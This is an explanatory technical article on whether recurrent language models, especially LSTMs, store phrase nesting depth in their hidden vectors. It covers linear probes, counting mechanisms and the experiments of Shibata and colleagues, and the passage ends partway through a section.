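# Reading phrase nesting depth from the hidden states of recurrent language models with linear probes

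## LSTM memory, phrase structure and linear probes

A recurrent language model is a neural network that processes text one word at a time and, after each word, estimates which word comes next. It carries information from earlier words only in vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers that it recomputes at every step. Words group into phrases, which can contain other phrases. The nesting depth at any point in a sentence is the number of phrases that have begun but not yet ended. To test whether the vectors contain this depth, researchers fit a linear probe, a linear regression that predicts depth from a vector, and then check how well it predicts depth in sentences it was not fitted on.

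In *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020) ran this test on the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the recurrent design that dominated language processing before transformers. An LSTM carries information about earlier words only in its vectors, whereas a transformer can draw on all those words directly. Any information about open phrases that affects an LSTM's predictions therefore has to pass through its vectors.

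### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the words so far. Training runs the model over a large body of text, feeding it the actual word at each position regardless of what it predicted, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average of $-\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_t)$. This quantity is large when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. The next word in the text serves as the training target, so no one has to label nouns or mark where phrases end.

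Phrase structure can still matter for the predictions. In *RNNs and LSTMs*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the sentence *The flights the airline was canceling were full*. The nearest noun before *were* is the singular *airline*, so to give *were* a high probability, a model has to retain the plural *flights* across the intervening clause. Keeping track of open phrases would help, though a cruder method might work often enough.

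### The LSTM update

Write $\vec{w}_t$ for the vector that represents the $t$-th word (its embedding). Shibata and colleagues join it to the two vectors left over from the previous step and a constant 1, giving $x_t = (\vec{w}_t;\, c_{t-1};\, h_{t-1};\, 1)$, and then compute

$$f_t = \sigma(A x_t)$$
$$u_t = \sigma(B x_t) \odot \tanh(C x_t)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + u_t$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot \sigma(D x_t)$$

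Training sets the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. Factors such as $\sigma(Bx_t)$ are called gates because a value near 0 blocks whatever it multiplies and a value near 1 lets it through.

The third equation updates the context vector $c_t$, the network's internal memory. At each word, the forget vector $f_t$ scales down the previous value of $c_t$, and something new is added. Where a component of $f_t$ is near 1, the old value is kept, and where it is near 0, the old value is erased. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the earliest LSTMs had no forget gate, so old values stayed in memory. A later paper added the gate so that the network could reset itself.

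The context-update vector $u_t$ is the new material added to the context vector at each word. Each component of $u_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 times a number between −1 and 1, so no single word can add or subtract more than 1 from any component of the context vector. The context vector itself has no such limit and can build up over many words, so an LSTM may be able to count.

The output vector $h_t$ is a squashed and gated copy of the context vector, and the prediction comes from it alone:

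$$p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

Here softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Because $\tanh$ compresses large values, two values a full unit apart in $c$ can be almost indistinguishable in $h$. For example, $\tanh(3)$ is about 0.995 and $\tanh(4)$ is about 0.999. It therefore matters which of the two vectors a probe takes as input.

These equations are unusual in that every gate receives the previous context vector as input, because $x_t$ contains $c_{t-1}$. In the most common LSTM, the gates depend only on the current input and $h_{t-1}$. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook defines it this way, as does the documentation for *LSTM* in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Shibata and colleagues cite Greff and colleagues for their "standard version", and the LSTM that Greff and colleagues take as standard does have connections from the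 context vector to the gates, called peepholes. But peepholes connect each component of the context vector only to the gates for that same component, and they do not add the context vector to the $\tanh(Cx_t)$ term. With the full matrices that Shibata and colleagues print, every component of the old context vector can influence every gate.

According to Greff and colleagues, the inventors of peepholes argued that precise timing requires the memory to control the gates, which it otherwise does only through $h$, and only while the output gate is open. The same reasoning applies to depth. A gate in Shibata and colleagues' network receives any count in the context vector at full resolution, while a gate in a PyTorch LSTM receives it after the squashing. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, including one without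 peepholes, and none did significantly better, but their tasks were speech, handwriting and music.

The names of these vectors also vary. PyTorch calls $c$ the cell state and $h$ the hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin call $c$ the "context vector", but later in the same chapter they use that term for the summary of a source sentence that a translation network's encoder passes to its decoder.

### Phrases and brackets

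Linguists call a group of words that behaves as a unit a constituent, or phrase. Part of the evidence is that the whole group can go where its pieces cannot. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, point out that *three parties from Brooklyn* can stand before *arrive*, while *from* on its own cannot. A phrase-structure tree records how the phrases of a sentence contain one another, with the sentence at the root and the words at the tips. Brackets express the same tree on one line. Each phrase gets an opening bracket with a label and a closing bracket where it ends:

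(S (NP She) (VP said (S (NP he) (VP left))))

S stands for a sentence or clause, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. The verb phrase that begins at *said* contains a second clause, *he left*, which has its own noun phrase and verb phrase.

The nesting depth at a word is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets to its left. In *She said he left*, the brackets for S and NP are open at *She*, so the depth is 2. The NP closes and a VP opens before *said*, so the depth stays at 2. A new S and a new NP open inside that VP before *he*, which raises the depth to 4. The new NP then closes and another VP opens before *left*, so the depth is still 4. All four open brackets close after *left*.

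Researchers take these trees from treebanks, collections of text in which every sentence has a parse. Linguists usually build a treebank by correcting the output of an automatic parser. Shibata and colleagues used the best-known one, the Penn Treebank, which contains text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Nesting depth depends on the annotation as much as on the words. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter gives two trees for Groucho Marx's line *I shot an elephant in my pajamas*. Five phrases are open at *in* if the elephant is wearing the pajamas, and three if Groucho is. Grammars also differ in how many layers they use. Jurafsky and Martin describe the Penn Treebank's grammar as very flat. It can put a verb and four prepositional phrases in a row into a single verb phrase, where another grammar would add a new verb phrase for each prepositional phrase.

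### What papers mean by depth

The word covers several quantities. For the example sentence they come out as follows.

| | She | said | he | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth (all open brackets) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Verb-phrase depth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Open-node count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Distance from the root of a dependency tree | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Shibata and colleagues work with the first two rows. Their nesting depth also counts the brackets that the Penn Treebank puts around each single word to mark its part of speech. This only adds one to the depth at each word, giving 3, 3, 5, 5. But they feed some of their networks the brackets as separate tokens, and in that longer sequence the extra pairs make the depth rise and fall around every word.

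Verb-phrase depth is one kind of category depth, which counts only the open brackets of one label. Category depth can also be reduced to a simpler yes-or-no target, such as whether a word is inside any verb phrase. For the example sentence, the answers are no, yes, yes, yes.

The open-node count comes from neuroscience. Nelson, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Neurophysiological dynamics of phrase-structure building during sentence processing*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of 12 epilepsy patients who were reading sentences, and wanted a measure of how much material a reader is holding at each word. They counted the words and finished phrases still waiting to merge into something larger. Each new word adds one to the count. When a phrase is complete, its parts collapse into a single item. In symbols,

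$$n_t = n_{t-1} - m_{t-1} + 1$$

where $m_{t-1}$ is the number of nodes that close at the previous word. This is close to the memory load of a parser that builds a phrase only once all its parts have arrived; Nelson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, took over this count for their LSTM probe and illustrate it with a sentence of their own:

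| Ten | really | ecstatic | cousins | of | four | teachers | are | quickly | laughing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The open-node count stays at 3 from *ecstatic* to *cousins* because *really ecstatic* has merged into one item by the time *cousins* arrives. It rises to 6 at *teachers*, the last word of a long noun phrase. The whole phrase then merges into one item and *are* adds another, so the count drops to 2. Because the open-node count includes every item that has arrived but not yet merged, it can keep rising through a phrase while bracket depth, which counts phrases that have begun, stays the same.

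Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, instead trained classifiers to predict one number per sentence from a single sentence vector. The number is the length of the longest path from the root of the tree to any word, so *She said he left* scores 4 in the bracketing above. Their sentences had depths from 5 to 12, which made eight classes. A classifier can do well on this task even if the vector contains no word-by-word count, because it only needs the maximum.

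The last row of the table is for a dependency tree, which has no phrases and instead links each word to the word it depends on. *She* and *left* depend on *said*, and *he* depends on *left*. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) uses "depth" for a word's distance from the root of such a tree. *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics for Understanding the Mechanisms of Pretrained* (2023) gives the root depth 1 and notes that earlier work usually gave it 0. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), depth is a property of dependency links that makes them harder for a probe to detect, rather than the probe's target.

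### Fitting and scoring a probe

A linear probe takes a vector $v_t$ from a trained network, usually $c_t$ or $h_t$, and predicts the target $y_t$ as a weighted sum of its components:

$$\hat{y}_t = w_1 v_{t,1} + w_2 v_{t,2} + \dots + w_n v_{t,n} + b$$

The network stays frozen during fitting. Least squares fits only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, minimizing the total squared error $\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2$.

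With hundreds of components available, plain least squares can fit chance patterns in the training sentences, so researchers often add a penalty on the weights. The L2 penalty, which Lakretz and colleagues used, adds $\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$. It shrinks all the weights and tends to spread them over components that carry the same information. The L1 penalty, or lasso, adds $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$. Under L2, shrinking a weight by a fixed amount reduces the penalty less and less as the weight nears zero, so few weights reach exactly zero. Under L1, the reduction stays the same however small the weight is, so many weights do reach zero. Shibata and colleagues used L1 to ask how few components a probe needs. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens either penalty.

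For yes-or-no targets, the equivalent is logistic regression. It passes the weighted sum through the same $\sigma$ as the gates to give a probability, $p_t = \sigma(w \cdot v_t + b)$, and chooses the weights that make the true answers most probable. It can be used with either penalty. Its usual score is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common answer is correct.

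Predictions of a number need other scores. The correlation coefficient,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_t - \bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

with bars for averages, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predictions and the true values follow a straight line. R-squared,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

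is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The two can come apart badly. Suppose a probe predicted 1, 1, 2, 2 for the four words of the example, exactly half the true nesting depth. The correlation would be a perfect 1, and R-squared would be −1.5.

The probes are linear because a large enough nonlinear network might work out the depth for itself from whatever traces of the words a vector contains, and we would then learn little about the vector from its success. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the vector's components. Conneau and colleagues also trained multi-layer classifiers, in case a property is present in some nonlinear form, and built training sets of 100,000 sentences to make this possible. Lakretz and colleagues caution that classifiers of this kind give only indirect evidence about how a network processes language.

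### Why the scores do not line up

Shibata and colleagues report correlations with bracket depth, Lakretz and colleagues report R-squared on open-node counts, and Conneau and colleagues report accuracy over eight classes. Converting these scores to a common metric would not make them comparable, because the targets differ. On *She said he left*, a vector that encoded the open-node count perfectly and nothing else would have a correlation of 0.89 with bracket depth. On the sentence about the cousins, the correlation would be 0.84 if the long noun phrase is a flat bracket around all its parts. Under Penn Treebank bracketing, *Ten really ecstatic cousins* would be a separate noun phrase inside the larger one, and the correlation would fall to 0.45.

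A probe's score also depends on which sentences are sampled. Words late in a sentence tend to be deeper, so a probe can score well by tracking position. To prevent this, Lakretz and colleagues sampled words evenly over every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8, which left 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences. Conneau and colleagues broke the link between maximum depth and sentence length in a similar way. A classifier given only the length was then right 18.1 percent of the time, barely better than the 17.9 percent from always choosing the most common class. Shibata and colleagues describe no such step. Sampling also changes R-squared, because the formula divides the mean squared error by the variance of the target. A mean squared error of 0.5 gives an R-squared of 0.9 if the depths in the sample have a variance of 5, but 0.5 if they have a variance of 1.

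Some targets also depend on words that a left-to-right model has not yet read. In the Penn Treebank's style, the word *Ten* is at depth 2 in *Ten cousins laughed* and at depth 3 in *Ten cousins of four teachers laughed*, because the later *of* puts an extra noun phrase around the first one. A network that has received only *Ten* cannot distinguish the two cases, however good its memory. The open-node count at *Ten* is 1 in both. The difficulty disappears when the input includes the brackets, because the extra bracket comes before *Ten*.

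## How an LSTM can count open phrases

A linear probe can recover depth from the context vector only if depth is close to a weighted sum of the vector's components. An LSTM updates its context vector by addition. If it adds 1 for every bracket that opens and subtracts 1 for every bracket that closes, the running total is the nesting depth. So an LSTM has at least one simple way to store depth linearly. Trained networks seem to follow this method closely enough for sentence-length strings, but usually not for much longer ones.

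### A counter in one component

Take an LSTM that reads brackets as tokens, with or without words between them, and follow a single component of its context vector, $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + u_t$. Suppose that $f_t$ is 1 at every token, and that $u_t$ is +1 at an opening bracket, −1 at a closing bracket and 0 at a word. The forget gate then never erases anything, and the updates accumulate:

$$c_T = c_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t = c_0 + (\text{openings} - \text{closings})$$

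Openings minus closings is the nesting depth, so this component equals the depth plus a constant.

The gates can produce these updates from the current token alone, because $u_t = \sigma(Bx_t) \odot \tanh(Cx_t)$. At an opening bracket, large positive values of $Bx_t$ and $Cx_t$ bring both factors close to 1. At a closing bracket, a large negative $Cx_t$ brings the second factor close to −1. At a word, a large negative $Bx_t$ brings the first factor close to 0, so the component barely changes.

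Without its words and labels, *She said he left* is the string ( ( ( ) ) ). Starting from $c_0 = 0$, the component goes through these values:

| Token | ( | ( | ) | ( | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update $u$ | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $c$ if $f = 1$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $c$ if $f = 0.98$ | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.94 | 1.92 | 2.88 | 3.83 | 2.75 | 3.69 | 2.62 | 1.57 | 0.54 | −0.47 |

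With $f = 1$, the component matches the depth after every token.

An LSTM can count in steps other than 1, including negative ones. Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018), in *Counting in Language with RNNs*, trained small networks on strings of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s, where each *a* works like an opening bracket and each *b* like a closing one. In their most successful LSTM, one component went down by about 0.4 at each *a* and back up at each *b*. A linear probe would recover the count by multiplying that component by about −2.5.

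An LSTM can also spread depth over several components, so that no single component has to match the total. As long as the forget gates stay at 1, a weighted sum $w \cdot c$ changes by $w \cdot u$ at each token. The sum therefore tracks depth if $w \cdot u$ is 1 at every opening bracket, −1 at every closing bracket and 0 at every word. For example, one component might count openings and another closings, and the probe would subtract the second from the first. Or separate components might hold the depth of noun phrases, verb phrases and so on, and the probe would add them up.

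### When the forget gate leaks

The function $\sigma$ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a trained forget gate may have a value of 0.98 instead. A bracket read $k$ tokens ago then contributes $0.98^k$ of its original value to the component. By the last token of the example, the sentence's opening bracket contributes only 0.80, while the bracket that closes it contributes a full −1. Other pairs also fail to cancel, so the count ends at −0.47 instead of 0.

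Writing $d_t$ for the true depth and $e_t = d_t - c_t$ for the error, the update gives

$$e_t = f e_{t-1} + (1 - f)\, d_{t-1}$$

Each token adds a fraction $1-f$ of the current depth to the error, so a leaky counter drifts fastest when many phrases are open. In the example, the depths before each token add up to 26, so the final error is a little less than $0.02 \times 26 = 0.52$.

Every value in the last row of the table still rounds to the right depth, but the final one only just does. The correlation between that row and the true depths is 0.99, even though the counter is about to miscount. A very high correlation therefore doesn't show by itself that the LSTM counts exactly.

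Unequal steps up and down cause a different kind of drift. If a component rises by 0.99 at each opening bracket and falls by 0.98 at each closing one, it is off by half a unit after 50 pairs, even if the nesting is shallow.

### Why a GRU cannot do the same

Even a simple recurrent network can carry out any computation if it has unlimited numerical precision and time, but real networks have neither. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) compared what the LSTM, the simple recurrent network and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) can do with finite precision and one update per token. The simple recurrent network passes its whole state through $\tanh$ at every step. The GRU is a popular design with fewer gates than the LSTM and no separate context vector.

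An LSTM can imitate a counter machine, which is a finite-state machine with a fixed number of counters. At each token, the machine can raise or lower a counter by 1, leave it alone or reset it to 0, and it can check whether the counter is at 0. The LSTM sets both its forget gate and its input gate to 1 to raise or lower a counter, only the forget gate to 1 to leave it alone, and both to 0 to reset it. The output vector shows whether the counter is at 0, because $\tanh(c)$ is 0 exactly when $c$, the cell value that holds the count, is 0.

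A GRU updates its state with

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

where $z_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 and $\tilde{h}_t$ is a $\tanh$ output between −1 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the new material, so it can never leave the range −1 to 1. The single gate also forces a trade. To add anything, the GRU has to give up part of what it had.

Suppose $z_t$ is always 0.9 and $\tilde{h}_t$ is 1 at an opening bracket and −1 at a closing one. The first opening adds 0.1 to the state, the tenth adds 0.039 and the fiftieth adds less than 0.001. If a closing bracket follows the tenth opening, it subtracts 0.165, more than the last three openings added in total. Fun and colleagues saw such shrinking steps in a trained GRU. With finite precision, the steps eventually become too small to change the state. The simple recurrent network has the same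 problem, because its $\tanh$ squashes the running total at every token.

Some parsers produce a sentence's tree as a string of brackets, which requires keeping track of nesting levels. Weiss and colleagues note that the published parsers of this kind used LSTMs rather than GRUs, and they suspect that this is not a coincidence.

*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) generalizes the idea of gates at their extremes by multiplying all of a network's weights by a number $N$ and letting $N$ grow without limit. This pushes every $\sigma$ to 0 or 1 and every $\tanh$ to −1 or 1. Later work calls the result a saturated network. In a saturated LSTM, each component of $f$ is 0 or 1 and each component of $u$ is −1, 0 or 1. After $n$ tokens, a component of the context vector can therefore be any whole number from $-n$ to $n$, so it has 201 possible values after 100 tokens. A component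 of a saturated GRU's state can only be −1, 0 or 1, however long the text.

Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) report in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* that the saturated LSTM's memory, measured in bits, grows with the logarithm of the text's length, while the memory of the other two designs stays constant. Logarithmic growth leaves room for a fixed set of counters but not for an ordered record of everything read.

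These theorems describe idealized networks, and trained networks can exceed the limits they set. Merrill trained networks with only two hidden units on strings of *n* *a*s, *n* *b*s and a final *c*, with *n* up to 1,000, and tested them with *n* between 2,000 and 2,200. The simple recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM all reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy. When he added a little random noise to the memory at every step, the LSTM stayed at 99.9 percent, but the GRU fell to 53.9 percent and the simple network to 49.9. So the other designs can count over a long range with finely tuned values, but small disturbances ruin the count. Merrill suggests that the saturated theory may describe networks trained on natural language better than it describes those trained on artificial strings, because methods that prevent overfitting act somewhat like noise.

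### Learning to count brackets

In a string of *a*s followed by *b*s, the count rises once and falls once, whereas the depth of a sentence rises and falls repeatedly. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, tested this harder case with Dyck-1, the language of correctly nested brackets of one type. They trained each network on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 brackets, then tested it on 5,000 new strings of the same lengths and 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 brackets. The network received one bracket at a time and had to mark every bracket that could legally come next. An opening bracket is always allowed, and a closing bracket is allowed whenever the depth is above 0. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every position.

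They also used shuffled languages, in which each type of bracket has to balance on its own but different types may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. Shuffle-2 has two types of bracket and Shuffle-6 has six. A machine with one counter per type can handle them. After ( [, for example, both counts are above 0, so either closing bracket may follow. (When the rules instead required the two types to nest properly, which takes more than counting, every network failed.)

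The table gives the percentage of the longer strings that the networks got right, as the median of ten runs.

| Language | Hidden units | Simple recurrent network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 4 | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle-6 | 8 | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |

On new strings of the training lengths, the GRU's medians were all above 99.8 percent. It fell behind only on longer and deeper strings, as expected of a counter with a limited range. The simple network scored at most about 55 percent even at the training lengths. The LSTM's worst run on Shuffle-6 scored 82.92 percent, so it was not perfectly reliable either.

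The task only requires a network to distinguish a depth of 0 from any other depth, so what Suzgun and colleagues saw inside the networks is better evidence of counting than success at the task. In an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, six of the eight components of the context vector moved in parallel with the depths of the six bracket types. Some units in other networks counted the length of the string instead. An LSTM with a single hidden unit learned Dyck-1, and the unit's value rose at each opening bracket and fell at each closing one. Two units were enough for Shuffle-2.

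A treebank's brackets also come in types, one for each phrase label. If a network kept a separate counter for each label, as the Shuffle-6 network did for each bracket type, each category depth would have its own component, and a linear probe could add these components to get the total depth.

### Near-whole numbers in a network trained on newspaper text

These experiments used tiny networks and artificial strings. Shibata and colleagues looked for the same behavior in an LSTM with 1,000 components, trained on raw *Wall Street Journal* text without brackets. The values in its forget vector cluster near 0 and 1, with more of them near 1. The values in its context-update vector cluster near −1, 0 and 1, and the distribution of values in its context vector has several peaks at whole numbers. Shibata and colleagues call this semi-quantization and report that it persists when they change the dataset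 or the size of the vectors.

The values of $u$ cluster near −1, 0 and 1 because its first factor is mostly near 0 or 1 and its second is mostly near −1 or 1. The peaks in $c$ are more informative. A component that the network overwrites at every word would copy $u$, so it would also have peaks at −1, 0 and 1. Peaks further out require the network to add near-integer updates to an old value that the forget gate has kept almost intact.

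To check whether the values between the peaks matter, Shibata and colleagues replaced each component of $u$ with −1, 0 or 1, using cutoffs at −0.9 and 0.9. They then found the words with vectors most similar to that of *her*. Before rounding, the top seven were *his*, *my*, *the*, *its*, *our*, *your* and *their*. After rounding, *'s* replaced *our* and the other six stayed. So the rounded updates still carry much of the information about what kind of word the network has just read. This is a fairly weak test of counting, because a small error in each update hardly affects which words look similar but can build up in $c$ over a sentence. A stronger test would be to round $u$ inside the running network and measure how much worse its predictions get.

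The counter is clearest in networks that did receive brackets in their input. Shibata and colleagues picked the component of $c$ in these networks that correlated best with nesting depth and plotted its value token by token for dozens of test sentences, each under 100 tokens long. The lines rise and fall in steps of almost exactly 1 and share the same levels, so they overlap in a regular mesh, even though the equations don't restrict $c$ to particular values. The same mesh appeared when they trained a network on Lisp programs, which consist largely of nested parentheses.

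Every sentence's line ends near −2. All brackets have closed by then, so −2 is this component's value at depth 0. Shibata and colleagues report that the depth is roughly the component's absolute value minus a constant. These observations suggest a counter that starts at −2 and falls to about −6 at depth 4. The researchers note that such a component makes the end of a sentence easy to detect, and the networks did predict sentence ends almost perfectly.

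The mesh shows a component counting brackets, but in a network that received those brackets as tokens. The peaks at whole numbers come from a network that received only words. They show that this network adds up near-whole steps, but not what it is counting, which could be open phrases, words since the last comma, or something with no simple description.

### Why the output vector blurs the count

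The count is much harder to see in the output vector, $h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot \sigma(Dx_t)$. In the network trained on newspaper text, the distribution of values in $h$ has peaks near 0, ±0.75 and ±1, as it should if the values in $c$ are whole numbers. Since $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76 and $\tanh(2)$ is 0.96, a value of 1 in $c$ produces a separate peak, but values of 2 and above all end up close to 1.

A small change in the output gate can then hide a difference of two open phrases. With the gate at 0.90, a count of 4 gives an output of 0.899, and with the gate at 0.93, a count of 2 gives 0.897. When Shibata and colleagues plotted the best counting component of $c$ against depth, the points lay close to a straight line, while the matching component of $h$ was scattered. In the network that received both words and brackets, the absolute value of this $h$ component ranged widely between 0 and 1. They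 attribute the scatter to the output gate, because $\tanh(c)$ barely varies at large depths.

Because predictions depend on $h$ alone, it is unclear how the network could use its own count. If $c$ is −2 at depth 0 and −3 at depth 1, the two values differ by only 0.03 after squashing by $\tanh$. The output layer could put a very large weight on that difference. The gates could also use the count, since in Shibata and colleagues' LSTM they receive the previous context vector unsquashed. A gate could respond to the exact count and pass the result on through a different component. Weiss and colleagues similarly say that peepholes let an LSTM compare two counters reliably, which it cannot do through $\tanh$.

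### Where trained counters fail

The longest strings in Suzgun and colleagues' tests had 100 brackets. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the Dyck-1 experiment with ten one-unit LSTMs and added strings of 1,000 brackets. The LSTMs were again almost perfect up to 100 brackets, but none got any of the longer strings right. On average, the first mistake came at position 917. That average overstates how long the LSTMs counted accurately. The task only requires them to detect when the count reaches 0, so a counting error can stay hidden until the depth comes back down.

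They then tested strings whose depth rises steadily and then falls steadily, such as 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. On that string, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end because their count reached 0 too early. The LSTMs did better on strings whose depth rose and fell in smaller swings. A leaky forget gate would produce both results, since it loses a fraction of the current depth at every token. El-Naggar and colleagues name unsaturated gates as the likely cause, and in a brief inspection they found only a few networks with any saturated gates.

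The error formula shows how close to 1 the forget gate must be to keep the error below 0.5. The depths in that string of 1,000 brackets add up to 250,000, so the gate must be within about 2 millionths of 1. For a bracketed sentence of 100 tokens with an average depth of 8, a gate of about 0.9994 is enough. This helps explain how an LSTM can count well on sentences and still fail badly at 1,000 brackets.

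In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) studied a simple counting network whose memory is a single number. At each token, the network multiplies this number by a fixed weight $U$, then adds $a$ for an opening bracket or $b$ for a closing one. They proved that the network can tell balanced strings from unbalanced ones at every length if and only if $U = 1$ and $b = -a$.

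The string ( ) must end at 0, so $Ua + b = 0$ and $b = -Ua$. The string ( ( ) ) must also end at 0, and substituting for $b$ gives $Ua(U^2 - 1) = 0$. Neither $a$ nor $U$ can be 0, because a single bracket must leave a nonzero count, so $U$ is 1 or −1. If $U$ were −1, the unbalanced string ( ( would also end at 0, so $U = 1$ and $b = -a$.

This network is one component of an LSTM with a constant forget gate and fixed updates. A real LSTM's gates can respond to the state and might correct a drifting count, so it does not strictly need to meet the conditions. El-Naggar and colleagues trained the simple network on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets to classify whether openings outnumbered, equaled or fell short of closings. Its weights came closer to the exact conditions as the training strings got longer, but did not meet them. After training on strings of 8 brackets, the version without bias terms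 averaged 100 percent accuracy on its training strings, 94.4 percent on strings of 20 and 85.7 percent on strings of 50.

A perfect LSTM counter exists. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built one by hand for strings of *n* *a*s followed by *n* *b*s. It has three components, one of which holds the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s. To saturate the gates, they set the important weights to multiples of 127, since ordinary computer arithmetic rounds $\sigma(127)$ to 1. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, on strings with *n* up to 21 in the setup that worked best. The best network was correct up to *n* = 72. At 73 it began to accept strings with one *b* too few, again because the count ran out early.

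Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to the training objective rather than to bad luck in the search. On the training data, the hand-built network and the best trained one have practically the same loss, about 0.358, so exact counting gains almost nothing. Penalties on the size of the weights make things worse, because saturation requires large weights. With the weakest L1 penalty they tried, the lowest loss they found around the hand-built network was about 250, against 17 around the trained one. The ranking reversed when they penalized the number of bits needed to write down the weights, since 127 takes fewer bits than a finely tuned fraction. Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot optimize that objective directly, because the objective changes in jumps.

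Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested the same idea by further training networks that already solved their tasks perfectly. These were small recurrent networks of a more general kind than LSTMs, and one task was Dyck-1. Gradient descent with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty moved the networks away from the perfect solution and made them perform worse on test strings. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) likewise reports that a mismatch between the training objective and the LSTM's internal dynamics often makes the counter collapse.

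Newer experiments have given broadly similar results. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), 19 LSTM runs on a set of fifteen tasks fitted their training lengths. Twelve of those runs also worked on much longer inputs, and all twelve were on tasks that a finite-state machine can solve without counters.

In 2018, Fun and colleagues reported two LSTMs that performed well on strings orders of magnitude longer than their training strings. Lan and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no network trained by gradient descent that did so for languages such as Dyck-1 or matched *a*s and *b*s. Fun and colleagues had trained 20 two-unit LSTMs with peepholes on strings with *n* up to 10, and two of them were still correct at *n* = 100,000, where the researchers stopped testing. The other 18 reached *n* = 18 on average, and the best LSTM without peepholes reached *n* = 32. Two runs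 are too few to credit the peepholes with confidence, but they show that ordinary training can occasionally find a nearly exact counter. The design resembles Shibata and colleagues' LSTM in that its gates have direct access to the count.

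## Predicting depth when the brackets are in the input

Shibata and colleagues got their near-perfect depth predictions from LSTMs that received the brackets of each sentence's parse as ordinary input tokens. A single component of the context vector was enough to predict depth when the brackets had no labels, but a regression on many components was needed when they had labels such as NP and VP. Because depth can be computed by counting opening and closing brackets, the scores are better evidence about how an LSTM stores a count than about whether it can find phrases without being given the brackets.

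### Five versions of the same sentences

The researchers wrote out the *Wall Street Journal* sentences of the Penn Treebank in five ways. The table shows the noun phrase *a nonexecutive director* in each.

| Version | Contents | Example | Vector size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paren | Plain brackets | ( ) | 100 |
| Paren+W | Plain brackets and words | ( a nonexecutive director ) | 1,000 |
| Tag | Labeled brackets | (NP (DT DT) (JJ JJ) (NN NN) NP) | 200 |
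| Tag+W | Labeled brackets and words | (NP a nonexecutive director NP) | 1,000 |
| Words | Words | a nonexecutive director | 1,000 |

DT, JJ and NN stand for determiner, adjective and common noun. In the labeled versions, "(NP" and "NP)" are two separate tokens, and the LSTM receives each one as an arbitrary number, so nothing in the input indicates that they belong together. Paren has a vocabulary of 2 tokens and Tag has 140. In Paren+W and Tag+W, the researchers replaced rare words with their parts of speech to keep the vocabulary under 10,000.

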